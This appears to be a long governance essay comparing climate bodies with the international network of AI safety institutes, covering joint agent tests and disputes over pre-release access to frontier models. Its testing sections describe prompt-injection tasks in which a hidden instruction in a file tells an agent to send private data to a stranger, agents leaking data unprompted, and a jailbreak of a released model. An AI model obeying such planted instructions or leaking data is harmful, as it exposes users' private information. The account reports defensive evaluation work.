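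Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, with authors in the room, and must agree on every sentence. They accept the chapters as a whole without debating each line. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the chapters, but they cannot keep a true sentence in the summary if a government refuses to accept it. The panel's procedures allow it to record a disagreement and go ahead, but delegates rarely do so.

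In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read than the summary. They showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, including China. Some governments feared that such categories would influence the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. David Victor and two others who wrote the report with him criticised the deletion that year in *Getting serious about categorizing countries*. Three of their colleagues on the report replied in *Political implications of data presentation* that any way of grouping countries has political consequences, so governments had reason to care about the choice.

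Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments at the same meeting had cut almost three-quarters of his section of the summary, sometimes because of objections from only one or two countries. He did not accuse them of inserting falsehoods, and the remaining text was accurate but largely uninformative.

Governments also control the timetable. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya have tried to delay the next major reports, while dozens of other countries want them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, according to Prothom Alo.

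### A regime complex with cities and companies in it

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Keohane and Victor argued that climate governance had become a regime complex, made up of the UN treaties, the Montreal Protocol, clubs of large emitters, development banks and bilateral deals. They thought governments' interests differed too much for a single comprehensive treaty, and that uncertainty about costs and other countries' behaviour made governments wary of large commitments. They suggested that a looser arrangement might work better, because governments could move faster on some problems and change course as they learned, but warned that it could produce conflicting rules and leave gaps.

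A later decision fits their account well. In 2016 governments added HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, to the Montreal Protocol. This let them address a climate problem through a treaty that already had working controls, technical panels and a fund.

Most of the bodies Keohane and Victor discussed were intergovernmental. Since then, thousands of cities and companies have made climate pledges, with uneven results. Katharina Michaelowa and Axel Michaelowa (2017) checked 109 transnational climate initiatives for four features: an emissions target, incentives to meet it, a baseline, and a monitoring procedure. About half had none, and fewer than 15 per cent had three or more.

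Cities have perhaps the better record. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 members of the EU Covenant of Mayors, who had promised to cut emissions by at least 20 per cent by 2020, and found that about 60 per cent were on track. But the cities did not achieve this alone, because the European Commission had founded the covenant and a city's emissions also fall when national policy makes electricity cleaner. Liliana Andonova, Thomas Hale and Charles Roger (2017) found that cities and companies joined such networks more often in countries with ambitious national policies. The networks seem to add to state action more than they replace it.

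Xiaoyan Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 60 per cent reported success, 9 per cent failed, and 31 per cent stopped mentioning the target. Reported progress can also be overstated. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) looked at 115 companies that had reported a 31 per cent fall in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. The fall was only about 10 per cent without the renewable energy certificates the companies had bought, which often do not lead to new wind or solar power.

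Networks can also collapse when politics changes. The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the UN helped set up in 2021, around the time Donald Trump returned to office, after Republican politicians threatened members with antitrust action. The alliance closed in October 2025. The threat of state action, which Scharpf calls the shadow of hierarchy, normally makes companies cooperate, but here it encouraged them to stop.

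At the Antalya conference, around 80 countries signed up to a new goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). A related package also includes actions by 37 cities and more than 260 businesses, but by its own account it does not deliver everything the goal requires, as Down To Earth's *COP31 Update* notes. It is too early to judge the results.

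### The United States outside the room

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a year after Trump ordered the withdrawal. That month he ordered the government to leave the UNFCCC, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. Withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect one year after formal notice, so the order could not end American membership before 2027. The IPCC has no founding treaty, so a government can just stop attending and paying. The United States sent no delegates to the climate conference in 2025 or 2026, according to CBS News.

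American scientists can still write for the IPCC. Since the government stopped nominating authors, a group of American universities has done so, working with a scientific society with observer status. But these scientists have no vote on the summary, and only the government can speak for the United States when delegates go through it line by line.

The United States stayed away from the talks in Antalya and so could not block anything there, but the talks still failed. Elsewhere it has obstructed climate rules even under majority voting. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, was due to adopt a charge on ships' emissions. The American government threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

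### The convention and the IPCC on the seven dimensions

The table covers the convention together with the Paris Agreement, since the same governments run both by the same procedure.

| Dimension | UNFCCC | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Mixed: national governments set pledges, and the conference sets common rules | Mixed: national governments share authority with an intergovernmental panel |
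| Functional scope | Mixed: emissions, adaptation and finance, but not trade or ozone | State-centred: one panel assesses the science, the effects and the possible responses |
| Resources | Mixed: governments control policy and public money, but companies control much of the investment | Mixed: governments pay for meetings and staff, but scientists supply the expertise |
| Interests | Networked: each government chooses its own target | Mixed: a government can remove a sentence from the summary but not from the chapters |
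| Norms | Mixed: sovereignty and aid for poorer countries, but also self-chosen targets and carbon markets | Mixed: governments' right to approve, and scientists' right to judge evidence |
| Decision-making | State-centred: governments decide as formal equals | Mixed: governments approve the summary, but authors can reject inaccurate wording |
| Implementation | Mixed: duties to submit pledges and report, but none to meet the target | Networked: nobody has to act on the findings |

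The IPCC's "mixed" label on decision-making is the hardest to justify, because that category was meant for unequal governments or agencies that act independently, not for scientists with a limited veto. But "networked" would overstate the scientists' power, since governments choose the outline and the schedule, and a single delegation can often get an accurate sentence deleted.

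## How do national AI safety institutes decide together?

The government bodies that test AI models have no published voting rule. Climate negotiators have argued about a voting rule for thirty years, but the lack of one has caused the AI bodies much less trouble, partly because they make smaller decisions. The Network's members run joint tests and write guidance, and a typical disagreement is over whether an AI system acted safely when it sent a patient's data to a doctor.

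### From Seoul to San Diego

The United States and Britain announced their institutes in November 2023, and pairs of institutes began to cooperate before any network existed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the early agreements. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain and opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office about evaluation tools. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France.

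On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement says cooperation "may include" activities such as exchanging test methods and sharing information about models, and it often adds "where appropriate". The UK government announced on the same day that the signatories had committed to launching a network, which is firmer than anything in the text.

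Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members, while Kenya became a member without signing. The US Secretaries of Commerce and State, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, confirmed the list of ten members in September 2024. The founding documents do not explain why it differs from the list of signatories.

China has never been a member, although it took part in the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. It would have been hard to say who should represent China. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, mention a Chinese AI Safety Network of several organisations, but they found little government involvement in it and little published information about it. Still, the phrase "key partners" lets founders invite whom they like,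 which is one of the attractions of informal networks that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni described.

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the members' first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Developers, academics, campaigners and scientists from other countries also attended. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the ten members had already agreed on a mission statement and four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret results, and the inclusion of more countries. They had also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have, including reproducibility. The American institute became the first chair.

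The meeting's largest promise was more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text. Each funder chose its own amount. Counting only one year of the Australian and Korean contributions, the total is about $11.3 million. Two private foundations and a fund backed by both developers and philanthropists contributed $4.25 million of this. The United States planned to provide its $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

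In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. Britain became "Network Coordinator", a role the UK government described as helping to shape rigorous ways to measure AI.

### What the Network has not written down

The Network's public documents contain no procedure for admitting or expelling a country. The Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024, so there are no past cases to learn from either. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations", and all of them are AI safety institutes or offices with a government mandate. A private testing company could presumably attend a meeting but not join.

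The documents also contain little about who sets the agenda. Before the San Francisco meeting, NIST announced that the members would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, but later announcements do not report what the members decided, who chose Britain as coordinator, or whether a coordinator has less authority than a chair. The British institute has referred to its role "in 2026", which may mean the job lasts a year. In practice, whoever hosts a meeting or leads a test seems to have the most influence over its content.

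No published text contains a voting rule. The members "agree", "align" or reach "consensus", but nobody has explained what happens if one of them objects. Members have no obligations, so they are free to skip a test, ignore the guidance or stay away from a meeting.

### One joint test, step by step

Because the institutes have so few written rules, their joint tests are the best evidence of how they work. The institutes have published three: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one in July 2025 on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools such as e-mail. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed report on the agent exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Nine members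 took part. The United States did not, although the cybersecurity testers used code that the American center had written.

The purpose was to improve testing methods, and the results for particular models mattered less. For the fraud and leakage part, the institutes took most of their tasks from public test sets, because few sets for agents existed. France contributed one of these sets, and the American company Scale AI had built another. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, like finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A few were harmless but easy to get wrong, such as a request to post several messages, one containing a password.

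Two models acted as agents, and two more acted as judges that scored the agents' behaviour. Seah and colleagues do not name them. They say the selection included a mix of large and small models, and of open and closed ones, but not who made the final choice. One of the two agents had closed weights, so the testers had to use its developer's service. The other models under test, like those in the pilot and the earlier language test, were free to download, so their developers could not have stopped the work by refusing access.

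The institutes chose the languages partly according to who could read them. They translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and supplied fluent speakers. They also had to decide how much of the computer code to translate, and agreed to follow the usual practice of programmers in each language. For example, a tool kept its English name in the Japanese version if a Japanese programmer would have left it in English.

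Singapore then ran the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and sent out the results with labelling instructions. Speakers of each language marked every response as a pass or a fail, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels for English. The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. The judges disagreed with the human labels in 15 to 41 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges misclassified it as a harmless request. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks per language, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

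Human labellers also disagreed with each other, for example over whether it is safe to send personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some labellers forced each case into pass or fail, while others marked it "not applicable". The institutes discussed such cases as they came up, but this helped only partly, and they concluded that next time they should settle the criteria before the test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they had dealt with a similar problem in the language exercise by adding a "not applicable" category to the labels.

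France objected to the judges' instructions, which asked each judge to work out whether a task was malicious before scoring it, although the testers already knew the answer. France wrote its own version, which also recorded whether the agent's tools had failed, and tried it on a different model. The main results are still based on Singapore's version, and the report presents the French one as an additional finding on method.

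A member that dislikes the method can therefore run its own variation, and the members don't have to settle the disagreement. This works because two scoring methods can be used side by side. It would not work for deciding whether a developer should postpone a release, which needs a single answer.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU ran the tests together, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also highlighted. They agreed on one basic set-up, with ten attempts per task and a fixed limit on how much text a model could process, and then each changed different settings. Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of test set mattered far more, since both models did much worse on one of the two sets. A body that picks the tasks therefore has more influence over how capable a model looks than one that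 adjusts the settings.

### Who runs the models?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to record what each member did. Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Singapore and Britain had leading roles in all three, while the United States led only in the pilot and Japan only in the language exercise. Australia led none but ran its own tests in two.

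Kenya and Canada did not run a model in any exercise, as far as the reports show. In the language exercise, Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili responses. In the agent exercise it also wrote tasks, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues argue that this gave Kenya a say in the content without the means to repeat the test or continue it alone. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The members best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili had little control over the testing tools, and there was no Indian member to notice those in Telugu and Hindi.

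Poverty does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada's position was close to Kenya's. Either country may have preferred to spend its time on language work, and lead institutes may describe their own part more fully in reports they help write. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

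### Eight agreements, five open questions and a guide

The discussions in San Diego led to a short UK AISI paper in February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points the members agreed on. Testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, and check the quality of both design and results. They should match the set-up to the purpose, because testing what a model can do at its best differs from testing ordinary use. They should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so policymakers can understand them. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

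Governments would probably not object to any of the eight points, because none of them sets a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous or specifies what a government should do about a bad result.

Five questions remain open. Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the model could cause harm? What should testers with limited time and money do first? How much should they publish, if a detailed method could help someone misuse a model? How flexible should a standard report be? How should they test a whole product, with its tools and safeguards, when most methods were made for the model alone? These questions came out of talks between the members and people from AI companies, so the companies had some part in deciding what counted as unsettled, even though they aren't members.

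By July 2026, three institutes had each published an answer to a different question under their own names. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible except sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. France advised testers to ask first which decision their work would inform and what result would change that decision. The AISI announcement links to all three answers without calling them Network positions. No institute published its own answer to the questions about theories of harm and the format of reports.

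The Network's first guidance document appeared in the same month, after a meeting in Seoul. The Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, wrote it for independent evaluators who test models for governments and businesses (NAAIMES, 2026). The document covers the steps of a test in order, from choosing objectives to checking logs for errors. It builds mainly on an American guide, NIST AI 800-2.

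Members can present the text at home as they wish. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces it as help for organisations that use automatic scoring to assess models, often with a second model doing the marking. In the agent exercise, the automatic judges had been wrong often enough to need human checks. The members said they would next work on guidance with particular attention to agents.

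### What an institute can promise

An institute can agree only to what its government has allowed it to do. Araujo and colleagues compared seven of the bodies in October 2024. The table shows the funding figures from that comparison alongside each body's position in government. The figures are old and cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of each body's size.

| Institute | Where it belongs | Regulates developers? | Funding reported in 2024 |
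|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No | £100 million until 2030 |
| US | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | No | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, a research centre | No | $37 million in 2022 |
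| Canada | Federal industry department | No | C$50 million |
| France | INESIA, a group of state laboratories and agencies | No | Unclear |

The EU AI Office is the exception because it can use any method it adopts from the Network's guidance to supervise companies, whereas the British institute can only recommend the method. CSIS saw this in 2024 as a reason for the United States to take the Network seriously. The AI Office was about to prepare a code of practice for developers, nearly all of them American, and working with the Office in the Network might help the United States influence the code.

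A larger budget does not necessarily bring more influence either. The American institute's budget was smaller than the British institute's, yet its guide became the main basis of the Network's first document.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included voluntary agreements with companies, tests for national security risks, and representing American interests abroad against foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming as a turn away from "safety", which later reached the group of companies and universities that advises NIST. The work changed less than the name, since the advisory group still has teams on risks and on chemical and biological security.

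### Whose purpose does the Network serve?

One can read this history as the story of an instrument that governments made and later adapted. Ministers announced the Network, two members of the American cabinet announced who belonged to it, and a foreign ministry helped to host its first meeting. In 2024 its mission was a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". After the change of government in Washington, its announcements emphasised measurement, trust and the adoption of AI. Synthetic content, the subject of the $11 million, does not appear in the announcements of December 2025, February 2026 or July 2026. In 2024 the members had agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, and by 2026 they were unsure whether an evaluation needed a theory of harm at all. (The two are different things, but the emphasis did move.)

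However, Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American renaming. Canada, Japan, Singapore and Korea have kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and Australia now has an AI Safety Institute too. No public record shows who proposed the Network's new name or whether anyone opposed it. The American view probably mattered, since it would have been awkward for the US center to stay in the Network under a name its government disliked, but this is an inference from the order of events.

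The work itself looks more like Slaughter's picture of officials who cooperate because they share a problem. The same seven Koreans and four Kenyans are listed as contributors to both the language and agent exercises. The agent exercise used two judges because the earlier one relied on a single judge, and it kept the judges' scores separate from the human labelling sheet after participants complained. Singapore and Korea then followed up one of its findings, that agents mishandle private data even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports their joint test of 12 routine office and web tasks. The two institutes seem to have decided to run this test on their own, as a result of contacts they made in the Network.

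*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, argues that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is therefore "increasingly nominal". The evidence for this is mixed. The United States did stay out of the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the Network itself had published by October 2026, a long gap after three in nine months. But the United States was still a member when the guidance appeared, and the guidance builds on US work, so it may care more about the guidance than about joint testing.

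The blocking test provides a little evidence. American participation was not essential, since the agent exercise went ahead without the United States, but Singapore could have stopped the fraud and leakage part by declining to run it. That is real independence on technical work, but no member is known to have tried to block anything, and the Network has not yet attempted anything worth blocking. Verdier's expectation that networks manage shared methods well and burdensome commitments badly has therefore been tested only on shared methods. On present evidence, the officials decide how to test, while governments decide who belongs to the Network and what it is for.

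### The Network on the seven dimensions

| Dimension | The Network in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Mixed: nine national bodies and an office of the European Commission |
| Functional scope | Networked: testing methods only, while other bodies handle regulation and incidents |
| Resources | Mixed: governments pay for staff and computers, but companies and universities supply the models and many of the test sets |
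| Interests | Networked: each member chooses what to join and can run its own variation |
| Norms | Mixed: respect for each government's own rules, but also self-organised science and the needs of the market |
| Decision-making | Mixed: government agencies that seem to act largely on their own judgement about methods |
| Implementation | Networked: no member has to use the guidance |

None of the answers in the table is state-centred, although government bodies hold every seat. The scheme showed the same weakness when applied to the Partnership for Peace.

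The answer on decision-making is the least certain, because it depends on instructions that governments do not publish. NIST has said that its center will advocate American interests in the Network, so at least one of the ten agencies does not claim to take part only for scientific reasons. If the other nine have similar instructions and happen to agree on methods, "state-centred" would be the better answer.

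## Who decides whether an institute may test a model?

Institutes can largely choose their own testing methods, but they need access to models that others developed. Access was a small problem in the Network's joint tests because most of the models were free to download. To test an unreleased frontier model, however, an institute needs the developer's consent unless a law compels access. In September 2026 it became clear that the developer's home government may also have a say.

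### What the developers hold

Outside testers usually send tasks to an unreleased model running on the developer's computers, and rarely receive a copy of it. The developer therefore decides which version they test, for how many days, and whether to switch off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse dangerous requests. If the safeguards stay on, testers learn how well those safeguards work, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got round them. The developer's engineers have also spent months with the model and often know best how to get good results from it.

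Sometimes outsiders don't know there is a model to test. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, points out that companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them.

In return for access, governments can offer companies mainly knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that they cannot easily get themselves. But the British government has acknowledged that it depends on the companies. Peter Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), described its testing work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. Private testing groups have even less to bargain with. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the best of them as relying on "whatever access they can negotiate".

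### Agreements without legal force

In May 2024, at the Seoul summit where governments announced the Network, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the commitments.

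The commitments are vague about outside testing. Companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, their "home governments" or other bodies those governments deem appropriate. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American company could keep its promise without ever showing a model to a British institute. This probably seemed unimportant in 2024, when the American and British governments wanted the same thing.

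Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that gave the American institute access to new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The American institute also planned to work with the British one on feedback to both companies.

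The US center made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards under these agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

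The terms of the British arrangements are harder to establish. Judging by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the agreement with Anthropic that Britain announced in February 2025 was about economic opportunities from AI. Testing still went ahead, and in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to two new Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

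The threat of regulation may have helped persuade companies to agree to testing at first. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in the same week that the American institute announced its first agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the federal agreement and wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". The agreements survived after California's governor vetoed the bill, which suggests that the companies had other reasons to take part, although new bills kept appearing, so some threat remained. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, warns that companies can still walk away from a voluntary framework at any time.

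### The June restriction

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers give government agencies and selected private partners access to their most capable models for 30 days before release (Breaking Defense, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified test for identifying these models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

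The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that participating developers would submit a model for American review before other trusted partners received it, and that the agencies would help choose those partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework voluntary with "mandatory implications".

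Ten days later the government used a compulsory power, export controls. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a weaker version of its Mythos 5 model for the general public. A researcher at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way round the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. One peer told the House of Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, because separating foreign users from American ones was too difficult.

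On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had also cut off people who defend computer networks in allied countries.

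The legal basis was uncertain because export controls apply to goods and information that cross a border, whereas a frontier model stays on American computers and foreigners use it online. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what counts as an export when a model is used this way. Anthropic complied while that question was still unresolved.

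The restriction worried other countries' institutes. When delegates met in Seoul in July, some asked the US government for earlier warning of any similar move, which is much less than a right of access. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, described the request in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). He also mentioned concerns that American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

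### Britain and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September for approved organisations only. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given the model to Britain's institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

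At that point, the decision seemed to be the company's. Ticong (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had "declined" to let the institute test the model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. The official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", and claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

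A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. In public, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters asked the White House and the companies about the report, but none immediately responded (Rozen). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had worked "to retain access" through talks at the UN General Assembly and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve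 us* quotes the published speech).

### A refusal, or a place in the queue?

Journalists have described the American request either as a ban or as a hold pending US review or approval. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the institute "won't be granted access" to the new models, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a "ban". Reuters, in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, reported that the companies were to hold the models only until a US review. Bloomberg's account, which NDTV Profit carried in October, also describes a policy that required White House approval first.

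The second version is better supported because it is closer to what Politico's sources said and fits the June executive order. It would still put a foreign tester at a disadvantage. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before release and the American agencies use all 30, the British institute will get it on the day of release, too late for pre-deployment testing.

Much less is on the record. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic announced that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, which suggests that the government had some role. The other evidence for the request comes from unnamed officials. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test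 latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to other models.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Nobody has published its date, and Anthropic might have had its own reasons for limiting a model with relaxed safeguards. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request. It is equally unclear whether OpenAI complied. De Zoete wrote that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, but OpenAI might have shared the model before the request or after an American review.

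The evidence that Britain regained access is also incomplete. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the rest of the latest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A published British pre-release test of either model would be better evidence than the speech.

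### Who could stop a test?

Anthropic could have stopped a British test of Mythos 5.1 by withholding the model, so such an arrangement is at least partly networked under the blocking test. But if the reports are right, a government blocked the test merely by making a request, without a law, an order or even a public document.

The events of June help explain why. The administration had shown that it could make Anthropic withdraw its main product within hours, and officials had considered mandatory licensing, according to LawAI, a legal research group. A company that was politely asked in September knew what might follow if it refused. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos, relays Politico's description of the choice as either withholding the models or displeasing the White House. This is Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy,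 but here the threat discouraged cooperation with a foreign agency, much as the threat of antitrust action drove American banks out of their climate alliance.

Membership of the Network did not protect Britain. It gives members no right to test each other's models.

Washington may have relented partly because of the British institute's standing. It is the best-funded body of its kind, with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration was worried about rogue AI agents, so it had some reason to accept British help.

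Developers may have wanted it too. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support, so at least one developer seems to value government testing. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked the White House to change its mind about Britain.

Other explanations are just as plausible. The *Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying. American policy was also changing more generally. Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. If the companies had to wait only for an American review, that review may have ended. We can't tell these explanations apart without the request or an account from someone who helped withdraw it.

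Britain got access by persuasion and could lose it. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Where a law compels access

The European Union can compel developers to give it access to models sold in its market. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at European level, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, including to the source code if necessary.

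The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is up to €1.2 billion.

These powers have limits. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to test every frontier model before release, and a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model off the European market. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. In the same month, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. (ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers, so this was not a test of them.)

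A conflict with American law would be harder to resolve. If the Commission demanded access to a model and an American directive like the one in June prohibited that access, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market. Drezner's account of great powers with large markets predicts this kind of stalemate, but it has not happened yet.

Britain has no equivalent law. When asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the government replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Its position has since become more open. Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

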